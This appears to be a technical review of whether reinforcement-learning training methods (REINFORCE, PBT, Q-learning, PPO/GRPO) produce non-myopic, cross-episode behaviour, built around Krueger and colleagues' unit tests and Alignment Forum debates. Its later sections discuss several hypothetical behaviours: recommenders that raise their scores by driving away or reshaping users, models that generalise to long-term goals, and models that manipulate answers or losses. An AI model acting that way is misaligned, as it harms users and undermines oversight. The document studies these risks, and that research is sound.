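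Nobody appears to have measured the term itself in PPO or GRPO. In *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021) derive it for agents that take repeated steps on stored data from one game, but they don't measure it. *BPPO* (2026) compares the gradients of different responses in GRPO. Two responses to the same prompt have much more similar gradients than responses to different prompts if both are correct or both are incorrect, but not if one is correct and the other is incorrect. This comparison measures alignment at one moment, not whether repeated steps increase it.

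A direct test could compare several steps on one batch with the same number of steps on fresh batches, and measure gradient alignment after each. This would take a lot of compute because alignment estimates are noisy when samples are few. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated the cosine between policy gradients twice, using different random samples. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, and 0.79 with 512.

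Studies of repeated steps have mostly looked at entropy and stability. Jin and colleagues made one, two or four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster under the standard limits and rise faster under the looser ones. This can be explained without an alignment term, because four steps at the same learning rate move the policy further than one. Rewards on the training problems improved, but average accuracy on new problems of the same kind rose by less than one percentage point. If repeated steps strongly favoured agreement between problems, we would expect more of the gain to carry over.

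*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and a variant of it. Of the runs with several updates per batch, 23 of 29 failed, compared with 8 of 45 runs with one. A run counted as failed if its entropy fell below 0.35 times its starting value or rose above 1.8 times that value. These were logged runs with differing settings, not a controlled comparison. However, entropy fell too low in some failed runs and rose too high in others, which a consistent pull towards deterministic policies would not produce.

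Limits on policy change make a large difference when training makes several passes over each batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a method without such a limit on a small copying task. Its final error was 2.0% with one pass over each batch and 48.3% with four. PPO and GRPO, which limit policy change, were much more stable with four passes.

### Reptile and the explicit derivative in route planning

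*Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares repeated ordinary steps with the gradient obtained by differentiating through them in reinforcement learning. Zhou, Wu and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a network to plan short routes through a set of points. They had 341 kinds of task, which differed in the number and arrangement of points, and wanted starting parameters that would adapt quickly to new kinds. One version of their method, like MAML, takes K steps on a task and differentiates through them throughout training. The default version switches to first-order updates after the first fifth of training to save computation. While training the full version, they also computed the direction Reptile would have taken and measured the cosine between it and the full version's own update direction.

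Reptile approximated the full derivative poorly, and the match got worse as K rose to 10. At K = 1, Reptile is joint training, and K = 2 is the first case with a curvature term. The results for these two cases were almost the same, so adding the term brought Reptile no closer to the full derivative.

We should expect some decline even where the Reptile analysis holds. MAML gives the second-order term at least four times the relative weight that Reptile does, and both weights grow with K. The comparison also used only the sign of each parameter's change, and the optimiser was Adam, for which the expansion holds only loosely. Zhou and colleagues say that the derivation is hard in their setting.

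Reptile's results on new tasks still improved with more inner steps. On one set of 300-point problems, its routes were 6.2% longer than the best known with K = 2 and 4.4% longer with K = 50. On one set of 1,000-point delivery problems, routes were 15.5% longer than the best known with Reptile and 21.7% longer with joint training, although the two methods were often about equal on smaller problems. The match with the full derivative worsened over the measured range of K, so a closer approximation to that derivative is unlikely to explain the improvement.

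First-order MAML keeps the curvature term and drops the shaping term. Its cosine with the full derivative was negative early in training and became positive later. A small correction can't make the cosine negative unless the gradient itself is close to zero, so the shaping term was probably large early in training. An expansion in small steps is therefore a poor guide to what either method was doing at that stage.

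## Policies whose actions change their next episode

An agent's actions can change the world as well as its own parameters. A news recommender, for example, influences who keeps using the site. The next episode then depends on what the agent did in this one, so the agent could gain by giving up some reward now to start from a better position later. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which training methods teach an agent to do this.

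### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Snow shifts the inputs of a crash predictor trained on summer data, but the predictor did not cause that shift. A system that warns drivers of collisions does shift its own inputs, because drivers who heed the warnings don't crash, which is the system's purpose.

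A less welcome case would be a recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It could raise its score by learning what users like, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict or narrowing the interests of those who stay, and the score doesn't show which of these it did.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *revealed* if it is present and not hidden from the learner, and say that a learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the corresponding behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of a small network, too little data or chance. If a learner doesn't show a behaviour in a complicated environment, that is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is hidden, so they made their "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

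Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour it would reward. A recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them, for instance by showing someone a good argument. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than giving the recommender an incentive to keep tastes as they are.

### The two unit tests

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both have mean zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error on the current step. But if the prediction for y₂ exceeds 0.5, the next y₁ is exactly zero instead of having variance σ². Keeping the prediction for y₂ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at every step and removes σ², so it lowers the long-run error if σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it keeps its prediction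 for y₂ above 0.5.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent doesn't observe that action, but its reward depends on it:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by ½ in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent gets 0 per round if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. Training is myopic, with a discount factor γ of 0, so each action should get credit only for the reward in its own round, and an agent passes the test if it learns to defect.

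Plain SGD passed the first test and REINFORCE passed the second: the learners almost never picked up the behaviour whose benefit comes later. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer training loop.

### Selection by an outer loop

Population-based training (PBT) runs many learners in parallel. After every T ordinary updates, it ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% (parameters included), and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. In the unit tests, PBT ranked learners only by their performance on the last step of each interval.

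Agents trained this way often failed by learning to cooperate. This was more common with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to select, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent.

Ranking agents by a single round's reward looks just as myopic as REINFORCE. The difference is in what gets the credit. REINFORCE credits the action the agent has just taken, and cooperating lowers that round's reward by ½ whatever happened before. PBT credits the parameters, which usually also produced the previous action. If an agent has cooperated with probability q in both rounds, its average reward in the second is

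−½ − ½q + q = −½(1 − q)

This rises with q. Selecting on one round's reward can therefore favour cooperators even when T = 1, as Krueger and colleagues found.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and are trained only by PBT. One agent switches to defecting and gets ½ while the rest get 0, so PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round, the first defector gets −½ and the new one gets ½. They say that the cycle then repeats, but the rewards in later rounds lead back to cooperation. By the third round, both defectors get −½ and the three cooperators still get 0, so PBT replaces the defectors one after the other. The same rules keep a population of defectors defecting, because the first agent to cooperate gets −1 and PBT immediately replaces it. Cooperation has to start with agents that cooperate often enough, for long enough, to benefit from their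 own past actions.

In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues isolated the effect of a longer time horizon by replacing PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the summed reward of the last T rounds. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. The sum then includes the extra point that an earlier cooperative action earned, whereas with T = 1 the outer loop credits the same action for the same reward as the inner loop.

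Other forms of selection can have similar effects. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this choice would favor those that did. But Carlsmith points out that choosing once among 1,000 agents may be a much weaker pressure than the gradient updates within each run.

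### Q-learning confuses an action with its circumstances

Q-learning can fail the second test without any outer loop. With γ = 0, it keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Here it chose at random 10% of the time.

If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and mostly defects after defecting, when they are lower, so the averages no longer compare the two actions under the same conditions.

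As a result, the agent alternates between cooperating and defecting. During a run of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns ½, so the average reward for defecting rises until the agent switches to it. The first deliberate defection also earns ½, but each one after that earns −½, so the average falls until the agent goes back to cooperating.

In the failed runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. An agent that cooperates in a fraction c of rounds earns an average reward of −½(1 − c), so −0.07 implies that it cooperates in 86% of rounds, within the 80–90% range that Krueger and colleagues observed.

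The agents failed, by continuing to cooperate, in 3 of the 5 runs the paper shows first and in 10 of 30 overall. The cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000. However, the team had given each agent an artificial memory of having defected after a defection, for a reward of −½, and always started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning often fails in this way.

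REINFORCE avoids this confusion because it doesn't pool rewards from periods when the policy was different. For given parameters, the present action is sampled independently of the previous one.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to the next copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. If a learner cooperates with probability q and its predecessor in that copy did so with probability p, the learner's average reward is −½ − ½q + p, so raising q now only lowers its reward.

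In both unit tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training, except in PBT with 10 learners and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. PBT itself may be the reason, because frequent copying in a small population soon makes a learner's predecessor likely to be a near-copy of it, so p rises with q. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

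The method failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes a user more interested in its topic, and users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small network that learns by SGD to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without PBT, which copied the most accurate ones every 10 steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

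The user base shifts in this simulation regardless of the training method, usually until only one type of user remains. PBT made accuracy rise sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Recommenders with PBT had caused more change than equally accurate ones without it at accuracies above 60%, but less at lower accuracies. Comparing them at equal accuracy matters because PBT might cause more change merely by producing better predictors sooner.

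Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best predictions in one copy may be wrong in another.

### The second-order term in the unit tests

Krueger and colleagues don't examine whether the higher-order terms of plain SGD and REINFORCE contain a weaker version of the same incentive. To check this in the prisoner's dilemma, let the policy cooperate with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let f = q(1 − q), the derivative of q with respect to θ. Then f′ = f(1 − 2q).

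Cooperating changes the present reward by −½ whatever the agent did before, so the expected gradient in the first round is −½f. The first update therefore moves θ by −½αf on average, and the expected gradient in the second round is

−½f + (α/4)f·f′ + O(α²)

The size of f′ is at most about 0.096, so even at α = 1, the top of the range Krueger and colleagues drew initial learning rates from, the correction is at most 4.8% of the first-order part. Compared with frozen gradients, the correction slightly slows the decline of cooperation when q is below one half and speeds it up when q is above one half.

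The extra point from past cooperation doesn't appear in this formula. Like the 10 points in the daily gift example, it raises the reward for whichever action the agent takes next, so its contribution averages to zero, however large it is. The second-order term is the same as for a two-armed bandit with fresh episodes in which one arm's reward is ½ lower than the other's.

From the third round on, past cooperation can influence the average path at the next order in α, because the size of the inherited reward affects how noisy the second update is. This effect depends on the squared reward, so it isn't credit for having cooperated, and a large inherited penalty would do much the same as a large inherited bonus.

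The separation is even stricter in the supervised test, where the two predictions are separate parameters and the gradient for the second depends only on that prediction and its own target. Changes to y₁ therefore cannot affect the second prediction's path at any order in α, so plain SGD could have failed this test only through random jitter.

A network that computes both predictions from shared parameters would not have this guarantee. Even in such a network, changing the variance of y₁ while keeping its mean at zero does not change the expected next gradient, so the first effect would come through noise. While the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the shared parameters receive less noisy updates, so a run might stay there longer. If the test instead had the second prediction change the *mean* of the next y₁, the link would appear at second order, where it would be easier to detect.

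Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence about large networks, which share most of their parameters. The results confirm that the first-order update does not depend on later benefits, but the second-order term could not depend on them in either test.

### When the state changes what cooperation is worth

The inherited benefit cancels in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperating reduces the agent's reward by the same amount after either action. Suppose instead that the advantage of cooperating over defecting in the second episode is d(C) if the agent cooperated in the first and d(D) if it defected. For example, keeping a workshop tidy might take less work if it is already tidy. Let R(C) and R(D) be the first episode's rewards for the two actions. As before, the agent doesn't observe which state it is in.

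After a first action a, the second expected gradient is d(a) times the value of f at the updated parameters. The first update moved θ by αR(a) times the gradient of log π(a). Averaging over the two possible first actions gives

f·[q·d(C) + (1 − q)·d(D)] + αf·f′·[R(C)d(C) − R(D)d(D)] + O(α²)

The first part is the ordinary gradient, averaged over the states that the policy produces. It depends on how often the policy cooperates but includes no credit for bringing about a better state. The second part is new and arises because the first action determines both the parameter update and the state that the next gradient comes from. This is a weaker form of the correlation that made Q-learning go wrong. With d(C) = d(D) = −½, the second part reduces to the (α/4)f·f′ of the prisoner's dilemma.

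An actual cross-episode incentive would look different. Let V(C) and V(D) be the average reward in the second episode after each first action. Giving the first action credit for that reward would add

f·[V(C) − V(D)]

to its gradient. The two expressions can easily have opposite signs. The second-order term contains f′, which changes sign at q = ½, while f is always positive. A bonus that the agent receives in the second episode whatever it does changes V but not d. And adding a constant to both first-episode rewards changes the second-order term whenever d(C) and d(D) differ, although it makes neither action more attractive.

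The last difference matters in practice because trainers routinely subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline has no effect on the second-order average when episodes are fresh, but it does when the policy's actions change its next episode. A trainer could then reverse the sign of the term by choosing a different baseline, so the term can't represent how much the policy gains by shaping its next episode.

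The effect of this correlation also scales differently from credit for the next episode's reward. The first action determines only the next state, so the correlation links each update to the one after it. Its share of the total movement is proportional to α and vanishes in a long run of very small steps, whereas credit for the next episode's reward would keep its full share.

It is more reasonable to look for foresight in higher-order terms when the objective already includes later reward. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) considers a policy that never takes some action, then changes slightly so that it takes the action with small probability ε at each step. The probability of taking it m times is at most εᵐ. If the action pays off only when the agent takes it several times, the payoff is therefore missing from the first-order gradient and appears only at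 higher orders. The payoff is still part of the objective, which is the total reward along a single trajectory. With γ = 0, however, the next round's reward is not in the objective at any order.

### A test that separates the two

An experiment could vary the later benefit and the baseline independently. Each trial would have two episodes, and the first would always take place in the state that follows a defection. Cooperating would reduce the agent's reward by 1 in that state and by ½ in the state that follows cooperation. The agent would get a bonus K in the second episode if it cooperated in the first, and the trainer would subtract a constant baseline b from every reward.

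The bracket in the second-order term then equals ½(1 − b), and V(C) − V(D) equals K + ½q. For q = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the predictions are:

| K | b | Credit for the next episode would add | Second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +0.336 | +0.0015 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.336 | −0.0015 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.304 | +0.0015 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.304 | −0.0015 |

The ordinary part of the second gradient is −0.144. Because there are only two possible first actions, the average second gradient can also be calculated exactly, without the expansion. It is −0.1425 for b = −1 and −0.1456 for b = 3, close to the predictions, and does not depend on K.

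Repeating the comparison at q = 0.8 would be another check, because the second-order term should change sign while the credit keeps the same sign. Doubling α should double the second-order term but leave the credit's contribution to the gradient unchanged.

For a neural network, the experimenter would have to estimate the averages by running many trials from one saved set of parameters. The experimenter should stop each trial after two episodes and restore the parameters and the state. In a longer run, K would add to the reward of later episodes and so act partly like a change in b. A running-average baseline would cause the same problem, so b should stay fixed. Adding population-based training and letting the same policy run for several episodes would provide a positive control. If the population's behaviour didn't respond to K even then, the test would be too insensitive to rule out an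 incentive under ordinary training.

No later experiment seems to have measured this term or repeated the unit tests on a network that shares its parameters. MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as equivalent to training with γ = 0, applies myopic training on a much larger scale, but its experiments concern several actions within one episode.

### Whether gradient descent alone can produce non-myopic behaviour

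Wei Dai and a commenter called Ofer discussed this question in one exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It took place under Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a post about training systems that only answer questions. Dai argued that gradient descent should not favour sacrificing one episode for later ones, since the gradient of a single episode's loss leads away from parameters that make that episode worse. Ofer, who had raised the possibility of cross-episode behaviour, agreed that this concern did not apply to gradient descent but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms. The results for REINFORCE and PBT fit this division.

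Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the parts of a network separately. Suppose the network could lower its total loss by doing worse on one example to make later examples easier. The parts that don't contribute to this sacrifice do better on that example, so the update strengthens them. Eventually they can take over, even though the sacrifice would benefit every part.

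This argument is about first-order updates, and the prisoner's dilemma calculations support it. The expected update lowers cooperation at every value of q, and for learning rates up to 1 the second-order correction is far too small to reverse the decrease.

In the exchange with Dai, Evan Hubinger suggested that agents that look beyond the episode might be simpler or easier for gradient descent to find, even if training gives no reward for doing so. Dai replied that a network would probably have parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the agent was fully myopic. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards within an episode and then cuts them off at its end. An agent in the real world, where one episode runs into the next, might keep applying the same discount past the cutoff.

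Dai's reply is convincing when looking further ahead reduces the agent's reward during training, as it does in the unit tests. It has less force if myopic and non-myopic agents behave identically in training, since the gradient of the loss then favours neither. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes and learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. It might collect just as many in the ten minutes as a model with the ten-minute goal. Such a model would be non-myopic because of how it generalises, without any credit having passed from one episode to another. Carlsmith adds that the model with the longer-term goal might even collect more within the ten minutes, for instance if that goal were simpler and left more of the network free for finding coins.

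Myopia across episodes also doesn't rule out manipulation within an episode. A reply to Demski's essay, *But how can we optimize it only “in one direction”?*, accepts that a model trained by gradient descent won't try to manipulate future questions, but warns that it could learn to manipulate the current answer or loss.

*IID vs Myopia*, a follow-up to *Partial Agency*, distinguishes independent episodes from myopic learning, which the earlier essay had conflated. If episodes don't affect one another, cross-episode strategies have no benefit, so there is no need to learn them. A myopic learner would ignore such a benefit even if it existed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is absent in the first case and hidden in the second. A learner that behaves well on independent episodes has therefore not been tested for myopia, and may behave differently once its actions affect later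 episodes.
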